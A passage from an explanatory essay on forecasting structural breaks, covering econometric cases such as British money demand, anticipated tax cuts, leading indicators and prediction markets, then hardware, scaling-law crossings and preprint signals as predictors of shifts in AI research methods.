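| 8 | 35% | 7.5 | 94% | 3.4 |
| 12 | 93% | 3.5 | 100% | 3.0 |

A forecaster who applied the American curve to Britain in 1984 would have been right about the direction and the final level, but would have expected almost no movement in the first year, when nearly half the response occurred.

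Hendry and Ericsson (1990) brought the learning curve to Britain in *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money in the United Kingdom*, published in a journal in 1991. It is unclear which parameters they borrowed. Castle and colleagues credit them with α = 5.0 and β = 1.2 from American data, which differ from the values Baba and colleagues had assumed. The values Castle and colleagues report would put the halfway point at 4.2 quarters, almost the same as the 4.3 implied by the British estimates. The match would be impressive if anyone had used those values for a forecast in 1984. But the British response was complete by 1990, so the borrowed curve helped to explain the shift rather than to foresee it.

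The American model also proved fragile. It had explained three episodes in which earlier equations failed, including 1985 and 1986, when M1 adjusted for prices grew by more than 20 percent. *The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1* (1998) reproduces those results but finds that the model breaks down completely over longer periods. The paper argues that the learning adjustment made people seem less responsive to interest rates than they were, and that varying the model's assumptions would have revealed the weakness beforehand.

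### How soon the British data would have been enough

Castle and colleagues also asked how early an econometrician could have estimated the British curve without American evidence. The first usable estimate, from data up to the first quarter of 1985, was α = 85.8 and β = 28.9. Taken literally, it implied that hardly anyone had responded by the second quarter after the change and that everyone would have by the fourth. One more quarter of data gave sensible values, which made the typical error of forecasts for the next eight quarters 55 percent smaller than with the old model.

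Knowing the cause thus helped within a year, but only in tracking a shift already under way. At first, a simple correction that added the recent errors to the forecast, without using interest on deposits, was more accurate than the learning curve, but the learning curve became more accurate after three quarters.

Even this comparison gives the learning curve an advantage, because Castle and colleagues made it more than twenty years later, when they already knew the date of the shift and that a curve of this shape fitted it. An econometrician in 1985 would have had to choose that explanation over others while M1 was moving unusually, with only three or four new observations.

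### Taxes that people see coming

British depositors were slow to respond, but people sometimes respond before a policy takes effect. Suppose a government announces in January that taxes on profits will fall the following January. A company that can postpone some of its business until then will pay less tax on it, so output may dip before the cut and recover afterward. A forecaster who expects the break when the cut takes effect will fail to predict the dip and may attribute it to something else.

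In a 2012 study of American data, Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn classed a tax change as anticipated if more than 90 days passed between its becoming law and taking effect. After a tax cut was announced, output, investment and hours worked fell until it took effect, then rose. Consumption did not change significantly beforehand. Mertens and Ravn estimated these average effects afterward from many tax changes and did not forecast the effects of any particular one. Their estimates imply that an announcement can move some quantities early but not others, and that the early movement can be opposite to the later one.

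In 2013 Eric Leeper, Todd Walker and Shu-Chun Susan Yang explained why households' foresight about taxes misleads econometricians. Households act on news about future taxes, but a standard model includes only tax changes that have already happened. Econometricians who use it therefore attribute households' responses to the wrong dates and causes. A longer data series does not fix this, because it still omits the news.

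Anticipation also makes lead time harder to define. A forecaster who reads about a tax cut a year before it takes effect is a year ahead of the legal change, but perhaps not ahead of the first response to it. Similarly, if a research funder announces that it will support a new field from next year, researchers may drop other projects at once to prepare their applications. Someone who dated the shift by the first grants would then count a warning as foresight even if it came after researchers had started to switch.

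### Leading indicators

Many breaks come without an announcement, so economists have looked for series that tend to turn before the rest of the economy, such as building permits and new orders. They combine several of these into a composite leading index, which can look much better in hindsight than it was at the time because its compilers revise the data and sometimes replace components that performed badly.

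In 1991, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested how well the American composite leading index predicted industrial production, using only the version of the index available at each forecast date. The index did substantially worse than in tests on revised data, which forecasters didn't have at the time. A list of early signs of the Transformer drawn up today would likewise benefit from hindsight.

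Adding a leading index to a model of the economy can even make its forecasts worse. Rebecca Emerson and David Hendry studied this practice in 1996, and Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, explains their result with *co-breaking*, which means that shifts in several variables cancel out when the variables are combined. If wages and prices both jump by 2 percent, for instance, the ratio of wages to prices stays the same. But shifts in the components of a composite index may not cancel out, because the components can shift for reasons unrelated to what the forecaster is trying to predict.

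Suppose a model predicts growth as half the value of an index. If the index rises by 4 because companies change how they report their orders, the growth forecast rises by 2 even though growth has not changed. The break in the index has caused a forecast error. Adding more components to the index does not remove this risk, since a break can occur in each new component too.

Forecasters usually treat leading indicators as regular information, with a fixed weight in the model. In their 2011 chapter, Castle and colleagues suggest that these indicators might work better as break information, used only to warn of a coming shift. But they also say that indicators of a break "seem elusive when needed". Surveys of what companies and consumers plan to do take so long to conduct and process that the results rarely arrive before a break, though they can still help once it is under way.

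Economists have tried hardest to build such warnings for currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value. In 1999, Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo tested three warning models, all proposed before 1997, by asking how well someone using them in late 1996 could have predicted the 1997 Asian crisis. One model's forecasts were somewhat informative, though not reliable, and the other two did worse. Berg and Pattillo concluded that such models may help to identify vulnerable countries but have limited power to predict a crisis. Castle and colleagues observe that most of the variables in such models are ordinary economic ones, so the models can work only if the next crisis has the same causes as earlier ones.

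### Search queries

In 2011 Castle and colleagues named two newer sources of information about breaks that looked promising, one of which was search engine queries. People search for symptoms when they fall ill and for cars before they buy one, and the search data are available long before official statistics. Jurgen Doornik had already found that adding such data markedly improved forecasts of swine flu cases.

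The best-known system of this kind, Google Flu Trends, used searches to estimate the current level of flu in the United States a week or two before the official figures came out. Its designers chose the search terms from about 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past observations. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by luck, such as those that were popular every winter. The system underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came in spring. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that it had later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Three-week-old official figures gave a better estimate of the current level. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

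Lazer and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble came from changes to Google's search engine that led more people to search for flu-related terms. If so, the link between searches and illness had itself undergone a structural break. They still got better results by combining search data with the older official figures. But such a system estimates the present, so even a perfect one would detect an outbreak early rather than foresee it.

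### Prediction markets

The other promising source was prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30 percent. The price combines what many people know, with more weight on those who bet more.

Prediction markets have forecast events with known dates fairly well. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections and found the market closer to the result 74 percent of the time. Refet Gürkaynak and Justin Wolfers studied a market where traders bet on upcoming economic statistics, such as employment figures. They reported in 2006 that its forecasts were about as accurate as surveys of professional forecasters, or slightly better.

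However, the accuracy of prices shortly before the outcome is little evidence of foresight. Castle and colleagues point out that every contract must finish at 0 or 1, so prices tend to drift toward the outcome as the date approaches and uncertainty resolves. Assessing foresight therefore requires comparing prices at a stated lead time. Castle and colleagues also suspect that traders, like most economic forecasters, generally assume that no location shift will occur.

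Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was a rare case in which betting markets gave direct odds on a possible break. The date and the two possible outcomes were known in advance. On the day of the vote, the odds still implied a chance of more than three in four that Britain would stay. Britain voted to leave, but one such result does not discredit the odds, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. Still, anyone who had planned only for the likelier outcome would have been unprepared.

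A more basic limit on using markets to forecast research is that someone has to think of the question first. In 2016, traders could have bet on whether a system without recurrence would hold the machine translation record by 2018, but only if someone had written that contract. A market can put a probability on a shift that people already have in mind, so it is useful alongside an announcement.

The econometricians who named these sources have since worked on reacting faster to breaks. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry assume that such breaks are difficult to predict. Their method first offsets the forecast errors one at a time, then replaces these corrections with an estimate of the new path.

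### What an announcement leaves open

An announcement usually gives the direction of a change and a rough date, but not the size or speed of its effect. The gradual shift described earlier, in which knowing the date and shape brought no advantage over simple correction, also gives an idea of how much it would help to know the size and speed. In a numerical example by Castle and colleagues, the average rises by a total of 1, closing about 18 percent of the remaining gap each period, while ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The forecaster sees one observation of the change and has to predict the next observation.

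| What the forecaster does or knows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignores the change | 0.118 |
| Repeats the latest value | 0.042 |
| Knows the date and the shape, but must estimate size and speed | 0.042 |
| Also knows the size and speed | 0.010 |

The last figure follows from their formulas, because only the noise would then remain. Knowing the size and speed would cut the error of 0.042 by about three quarters.

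The comparison understates the value of announcements because it starts after the first observation of the change, and the main benefit of an announcement is that people can act before then. For some decisions, they need to know only the direction of the change. A bank that expected deposits to grow in 1984 could have hired staff without knowing the growth rate to the nearest percent.

Forecasts can get worse even when someone correctly predicts a change in an input and the input's effect on results stays the same. Suppose that, in a judge's past data, strong teams nearly always had large computing budgets. The judge cannot tell which of the two produced the good results, but this hardly matters while they go together. Then a chip maker's published roadmap shows that computing will soon be cheap, and weak teams get large budgets too. The judge can foresee the change in budgets from the roadmap,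 but still has no reliable estimate of what a large budget does for a weak team.

In one of Castle and colleagues' examples, with 50 past observations, weak evidence on how to separate the effects of two such inputs adds ten times the ordinary noise variance to the expected squared error. A single observation from the new conditions cuts this addition to about 0.9 times the noise variance. (They print 0.5, but their formula gives 0.9.) The laboratory could get such an observation by running one well-funded project with a weak team before the chips become cheap for everyone.

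## Does new hardware show which methods will pay next?

New chips are a promising source of information for foreseeing shifts in research payoffs, because their makers announce them and publish their speeds. The best-known shift that hardware helped bring about began with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years, most image recognition research used networks like it.

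Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The processors on such cards, called GPUs, had been getting faster for years, and this was public knowledge. How much could someone have inferred from that trend before the contest results came out in October 2012?

### What a reader could have known before AlexNet

A GPU performs many simple calculations at once. This suits neural networks, because training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Researchers had tried training them on GPUs by 2005, but they had to rewrite their calculations as graphics operations, and the gains in speed were modest. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

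Much larger gains followed in June 2009, when *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng) compared a GPU with an ordinary dual-core processor on deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data. The GPU was 13 times faster on the smallest network and 73 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Training on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. The published deep belief networks listed in the paper had fewer than 4 million weights.

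In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of GPU to train the plainest type of neural network by backpropagation, a method already decades old. Their best network made 35 errors in 10,000 on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, against 39 for the previous record. Training it took 114.5 hours on the GPU and would have taken around six months on an ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the errors to 31 by combining several networks.

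Also in 2011, the group used GPUs to train convolutional networks like AlexNet, which apply the same small filters across an image. The group's entry in a traffic-sign contest misread 0.56 percent of the images. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on these projects, that was half the error rate of human test subjects and a sixth that of the best non-neural method.

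| Date | Signal | Notice before October 2012 | What a careful reader could have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CUDA | About 5 years | Methods made up of many identical calculations will become cheaper to run |
| June 2009 | Speedups of up to 73 times | 40 months | Networks ten times larger are affordable, but it is unclear which kind will benefit |
| March 2010 | First digit record | 31 months | Large networks can learn from labelled images by the old method, at least on small images |
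| March 2011 | Second digit record | 19 months | The first record was probably not luck |
| 2011 | Traffic signs | About a year | The advantage extends to photographs |

The 2010 record was weak evidence by itself, since chance could account for a difference of four errors in 10,000. The trend with network size was a better clue. The error rate fell from 0.49 to 0.35 percent as Cireşan and colleagues went from 1.3 million weights to 12.1 million, although a much deeper network with 8.9 million weights did worse than one with 6.7 million. The images were also tiny. An MNIST digit consists of 784 numbers, while AlexNet took in about 150,000 per photograph.

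By 2011 large networks were already producing better results in digit recognition, so a forecaster who predicted the same for photographs would have foreseen the spread of a shift rather than its start. Even so, the forecast would have been valuable, because most vision papers in 2012 still relied on hand-designed image features.

But knowing about the hardware early did not show what else a successful method would need. Raina and colleagues expected GPUs to transform learning from *unlabelled* data. One of them, Andrew Ng, was still working on that problem in 2012, when Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a network on 10 million unlabelled images, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 ordinary processor cores (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, 2012). AlexNet appeared a few months later and needed two GPUs and 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs. Someone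 who had read only about chips could hardly have known how much those labelled photographs would matter.

The hardware helps explain why the change was so abrupt. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown 100-fold to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold gain takes five to eight years, but a laboratory that moved its networks to a GPU got it all at once. Castle and colleagues expect a break in an output to come from this kind of break in an input.

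### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ideas that do not suit them may look like failures until the right machine exists. Backpropagation is a good example, since researchers had known about it for decades before GPUs made it practical to train large networks. Hooker also argues that as chips become more specialised, it gets harder for researchers to pursue ideas that the chips do not suit.

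If Hooker is right, a forecaster should ask which calculations the next chips will make fast. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the idea to text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it in several rounds instead of writing one word after another. Chips optimised for Transformers could keep text diffusion from being tested fairly, even if it were the better method in the long run. A forecaster would then expect Transformers to stay ahead for longer than their merits justify.

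The argument is much more useful for explaining which methods succeeded than for predicting which ones will. By 2009, researchers had run at least five kinds of method on GPUs: plain neural networks, convolutional networks, deep belief networks, sparse coding (which builds each image from a few reusable parts) and support vector machines (a popular way of sorting data into classes). Only convolutional networks took over image recognition, so predicting success for every method with a GPU version would have been correct about one time in five.

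Ranking methods by their speedup on the new hardware would have put the right one, convolution, first, but partly by luck. Raina and colleagues reported speedups of 5 to 15 times for sparse coding, up to 73 times for deep belief networks and more than 100 times for convolution. However, they compared the deep belief networks with highly optimised code for ordinary processors, and convolution with plain C and Matlab code, which is easier to beat.

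Research also influences hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can direct the design of chips, and that the dominant approach shapes the tools people build. Chips take years to develop, so one that specialises in Transformers reflects which methods were succeeding when its designers started, and may not indicate which will succeed next. The paper also advises researchers to anticipate new hardware and write algorithms for it before it is widely available.

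Plenty of hardware has arrived without a shift in methods:

- In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which spent a decade building parallel computers for logic programming, a style in which programs consist of facts and rules. Logic programming did not become the main approach to AI.
- In 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, roughly as brain cells do. Pulse-based networks have not displaced the ordinary kind.
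- In 2020 Nvidia released a GPU that could run up to twice as fast on networks with half of their weights set to zero in a regular pattern. Three years later, *First Tragedy, then Parse* still listed algorithms for hardware of this type as something researchers should develop.

These cases show why new hardware alone is a poor guide to which methods will succeed. TrueNorth could run pulse-based networks on little electricity, but they performed poorly on the tasks people cared about, and nobody had shown that larger ones would catch up. A forecaster needs to know how much a method improves with more computing, as well as what the computing will cost.

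### When the better method depends on scale

Earlier experiments had found deep networks no better than shallow ones. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues faced the question of whether deep networks didn't work or just needed more training than anyone had been able to give them. If two methods improve with compute (the total amount of calculation) at different rates, the one that is worse today can become the better one later, and researchers can calculate how much compute it needs to overtake the other.

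In an invented example, a laboratory measures the *loss* of two methods, a score for prediction errors in which lower is better. It finds

loss of A = 4.0 × C^(−0.05)
loss of B = 5.0 × C^(−0.07),

where C is compute relative to today's experiment. At C = 1, B is 25 percent worse. But B's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster. Doubling the compute cuts A's loss by 3.4 percent and B's by 4.7 percent. The two are equal when C^0.02 = 5.0/4.0, so

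C = 1.25^(1/0.02) = 1.25^50 ≈ 70,000.

| Compute relative to today | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| 70,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

To turn this into a date, the laboratory has to assume a growth rate for compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable AI models, so fourfold is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, B overtakes A after 8.0 years. The result is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents, because the laboratory raises 1.25 to a power that depends on that gap.

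| Gap between exponents | Compute at the crossing | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 7,500 times today's | 6.4 |
| 0.020 | 70,000 times | 8.0 |
| 0.015 | 2.9 million times | 10.7 |

An error of 0.005 in the gap could make the crossing about two years earlier or nearly three years later. The laboratory can be much more confident about the direction than the date, because it would have to overestimate the gap by the full 0.02 to get the direction wrong. The date also depends on the growth rate. At threefold growth the crossing takes 10.2 years. If growth stops after six years, compute will have risen only about 4,100-fold and B will not overtake.

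Small improvements to the methods can also move the crossing a lot. If someone finds a way to lower B's loss by 5 percent at every scale, the crossing drops from 70,000 to about 5,400 and comes almost two years sooner.

The same formulas give a rough estimate of the hardware lottery's effect. Suppose a new chip runs B four times as fast as before and leaves A unchanged. B then gets four times as much compute for the same budget and overtakes A at about 550 times today's budget, after 4.5 years instead of 8.0. If the chip instead favours A by the same factor, B overtakes after about 10.5 years. In this example, a one-time hardware advantage delays the better method but does not stop it. If every new generation of chips favoured A further, the delay could keep growing.

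A research judge trained on leaderboards could not foresee the crossing, because B sets no records until it happens. The crossing can be foreseen only from the slopes.

### Recurrent networks and Transformers, measured

Gundlach and colleagues measured such slopes for the shift with which this subject usually begins. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid on this text, they found

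loss of LSTM = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
loss of Transformer = 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which researchers call FLOPs. The gap between the exponents is 0.026, close to the one in the invented example, but here the two formulas cross at about 10^13 FLOPs, a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fitted range. The Transformer was therefore ahead at every scale tested.

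The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the easier of two target losses and 29 times as much to reach the harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Later refinements to the Transformer do not explain this growing lead. When the researchers put back older versions of four components, its scaling exponent only changed from −0.093 to −0.089.

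Someone could have made this comparison soon after the Transformer appeared, since the final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The results could have helped anyone still deciding whether to switch by showing that the Transformer's advantage would grow with more computing power. But the comparison requires a Transformer, so nobody could have made it in 2016. It also benefited from methods for comparing models at different scales that researchers worked out only later.

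The size of the gain is as uncertain as the date in the invented example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If the gap between the exponents changes by 25 percent in either direction, with the curves held in place at the low end of the tested range, the estimate falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. The statistical margins on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they don't account for the main risk, that one of the methods was poorly tuned. Switching off dropout, a standard setting, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on scaling LSTMs. They will usually have had less practice scaling a neglected method, so its measured slope may understate what it could do.

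Experts have already drawn wrong conclusions from slopes measured in small experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, and the rule favoured larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Later studies traced the error partly to the small models used to derive the first rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency at 2023 compute budgets, and that the gain grows with scale.

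Estimates of how much the Transformer contributed also differ widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate a sevenfold gain, about 20 percent of nine years' algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the share at 72 percent at 2023 compute budgets, partly because they let the gain grow with compute. Anyone who had assumed a fixed sevenfold gain would have underestimated how far Transformers would outperform other architectures.

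Some methods may even do harm in small experiments and help in large ones, as method B does. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each input passes through only part of the network: a gain of a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOPs and a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. Someone could easily mistake the smaller gain for noise. A laboratory with a large budget would notice the change first, and everyone else would have to infer it from the trend across smaller runs or wait for the laboratory to publish.

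### Roadmaps and algorithmic progress

Chip makers publish some of the information needed for the crossing calculation. In March 2025, Nvidia named new generations of its AI chips for each year up to 2028. But the compute in a training run also depends on how many chips a company buys and how long it runs them. At the 100-fold to 1,000-fold growth per decade that Cireşan and colleagues reported, better chips alone would take 16 to 24 years to supply the 70,000-fold increase in the example. The rest of the fourfold yearly growth has to come mostly from spending, which can't be predicted from a chip roadmap.

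A hardware roadmap can also be used to guess at finer choices of method, with mixed success. Nvidia designed its Rubin chips, due in 2026, to be especially fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained some of its Claude models with 8-bit numbers, in line with this design. After the company released new figures in December 2026, Nesov changed the guess to 16-bit numbers and halved the estimate of the computing resources involved. Both versions are an outsider's guesses, but they show how a plausible inference from a chip to a method can fail.

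Those figures raise a bigger doubt about forecasting from hardware. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and now its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier, though Nesov suspects that the largest models used more. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A forecaster who expected new capabilities only from larger training runs would therefore have missed much of that year's progress.

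Some of that progress does not appear in pretraining loss, the measure used in most crossing calculations. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. Comparing their pretraining loss curves would have wrongly favored GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss.

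Pretraining progress has also sped up suddenly, and more compute can hardly explain it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend with one bend to the loss of OpenAI's models since 2022. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and the old relation between loss and compute still held, compute would now have to grow about 4^7, or 16,000-fold, a year to produce the faster fall. Likelier causes are better methods, better data, or training text that resembles the test more closely, since the test came from OpenAI's own code.

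Data can matter more than the design of the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. A forecaster watching chips would have learned little about either gain and, as with ImageNet's labelled photographs, would have needed information about data.

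Compute still matters despite Kaplan's statement, because algorithmic progress is hard to separate from growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gain they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the corrected rule for dividing compute. Both are algorithmic advances, but most of their value comes from the growth in compute budgets. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Transformers with mixture of experts gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, simply because compute budgets grow, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

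This problem probably affects a company's own figures less. In another made-up example, Davidson supposes that a company trains a model on 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and estimates that last year's algorithms would have needed 10^26, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company tested the new algorithms at last year's budget instead, the gain might be 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the distortion is small for companies that compare algorithms every few months, because budgets do not grow much in between. Kaplan's claim may therefore be broadly right about recent years, while over a decade the growth in compute strongly influenced which algorithms won. Kaplan, too, considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which uses it for experiments as well as final training runs.

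A chip roadmap may be most useful to a laboratory as a schedule for retesting methods it has set aside. In the example, method B is 25 percent worse than A at today's compute, 19 percent worse at ten times as much and 14 percent worse at a hundred times. Running both methods at all three scales would use about 0.3 percent of the compute needed for a single run at the scale where B catches up with A. If B's disadvantage shrank, the laboratory would have years to learn how to use B well, and could repeat the comparison at a larger scale whenever new chips made that affordable. Otherwise, it could drop B until someone improved it.

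## Did preprints show earlier paradigm shifts before the breakthrough paper?

Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online as preprints before a journal or conference accepts them. Preprints show which methods researchers rely on and which they doubt, so a large collection might show a dominant method losing support before its successor arrives. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) looks for such signs around two well-known changes, the move from recurrent networks to Transformers in language processing and the move from hand-designed image features to deep networks in computer vision. It calls these changes paradigm shifts, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for when a field replaces its shared methods and assumptions.

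In the language case, the reported lead is about six years. Five of those years reflect the slowness of the citation index used for comparison, so the lead over the Transformer paper itself is only about one year.

### Why the citation index is slow

The slow index is the disruption index, which can also hide simultaneous breakthroughs. Its formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. With F = 40, B = 10 and R = 50, the score is 0.30. If the references are famous and R is 950, the score drops to 0.03, even though just as many people cite the paper itself.

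The score keeps changing as citations arrive, so researchers have to choose when to stop counting. Many stop after five years and call the result CD₅. According to *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a fixed window gives papers from different years the same time to collect citations. The Transformer paper came out in June 2017, so nobody could calculate its CD₅ before June 2022.

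A shorter window gives a score sooner, but the score is less reliable. Chen, Bornmann and Bu (2025), in *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows*, tested this on millions of papers in physics, economics, nursing and immunology. Scores were unstable after three years, while ten-year scores agreed with the final classification more than 80 percent of the time. Extreme cases were easier to identify, and five years were enough to find 60 to 80 percent of them. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) describes two papers whose scores had apparently not settled after 15 years.

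In the language case, waiting for CD₅ scores would not have revealed the shift. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues calculated CD₅ and two related measures for papers from before, during and after the shift, and all three stayed close to zero. The 2014 paper that introduced attention scored +0.10, and BERT, a very influential 2018 Transformer, scored −0.06. The Transformer paper had no usable score because the citation database had split its record. The six-year lead is therefore a lead over the earliest date on which the index could have detected the shift, although it never did.

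Other researchers doubt that the index measures paradigm shifts. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, defend it as a narrower measure of whether a paper replaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) asks why citing a paper without also citing its references should count as evidence that the paper is groundbreaking.

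Plain citation counts would have been a stronger baseline. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested how well various measures pick out papers honoured by prizes such as the Nobel from a pool of 10.7 million. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a random honoured paper scores higher than a random other paper, so guessing gives 0.5. The original disruption index averaged 0.47 and the citation count 0.95. Prize committees may favour much-cited work, which would inflate the citation count's score. Still, an observer could have tracked citations to the Transformer paper as they accumulated from 2017 onward, without waiting for a five-year window to close.

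### How the study turned abstracts into signals

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues collected 39,116 language papers from 2013 to 2022 and 35,265 vision papers from 2010 to 2019, all from the preprint server arXiv. A keyword filter narrowed these to the topics where the shifts took place, leaving 23,567 language papers and 19,243 vision papers. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to label each paper from its title and abstract. The labels recorded what type of model the paper used and whether it assumed, disputed or reported limitations of the dominant approach, which was recurrence in language and hand-designed features in vision.

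From these labels the researchers calculated four signals for every quarter:

- *Adoption* is the share of papers whose method assumes the dominant approach.
- *Contestation* is the share that dispute it.
- *Stress* is the share that report its limitations.
- *Surprise* measures how much the mix of model types has changed since the previous quarter.

Surprise is the only measure that needs a formula. If pᵢ is the share of model type i this quarter and qᵢ was its share last quarter, surprise is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all types. If two types start out equal and one rises to 90 percent within a quarter, surprise reaches 0.37. If the same rise is spread evenly over four quarters, surprise never exceeds 0.04, even though the final shares are the same. The measure is also unreliable when there are few papers, because a handful of unusual ones can change the mix. Surprise failed on the language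 data, which had both problems.

The researchers calculated each signal's average μ and standard deviation σ over a fixed baseline period at the start of the data. They smoothed each signal by averaging it over two quarters. An alarm occurred in the first quarter after the baseline when the smoothed signal rose above μ + 2σ and stayed there for the next quarter. They fixed this rule before running the detection step.

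The rule reacts only to rises. If researchers abandoned the dominant approach, adoption would fall, and no fall could set off an alarm.

### Two lead times

The first alarm in the language data came in the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the Transformer paper. In vision, the first alarm came one quarter after AlexNet.

| Field | Signal | Alarm | Ahead of CD₅ | Relative to the breakthrough |
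|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Adoption | Q1 2016 | 25 quarters | 5 quarters before |
| Vision | Contestation | Q1 2013 | 19 quarters | 1 quarter after |
| Vision | Surprise | Q1 2014 | 15 quarters | 5 quarters after |
| Vision | Stress | Q2 2014 | 14 quarters | 6 quarters after |

The two lead times always differ by 20 quarters, the length of the CD₅ window. An alarm four years after the Transformer paper would still have come a year before the index. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge this and call the longer figure an "observability lead". For someone choosing projects, the lead over the breakthrough matters much more, since Transformers were already well known by 2022.

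The vision result is fast detection, not foresight. Hand-designed features fell from 45 percent of papers in 2010 to 1 percent in 2019, and years of that decline were still ahead in spring 2013. A vision researcher who noticed then that more and more papers were disputing these features could have switched well before most of the field. But AlexNet's margin of victory had already been a reason to switch a few months earlier.

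The researchers also ran the method on topics where no such shift should appear. In language, no signal crossed the threshold. In vision, contestation crossed it 19 quarters later than in the main set, but stress crossed it only four quarters later. Deep learning had spread so widely that even papers on datasets and classical geometry argued against hand-designed features.

### Was recurrence in trouble, or winning?

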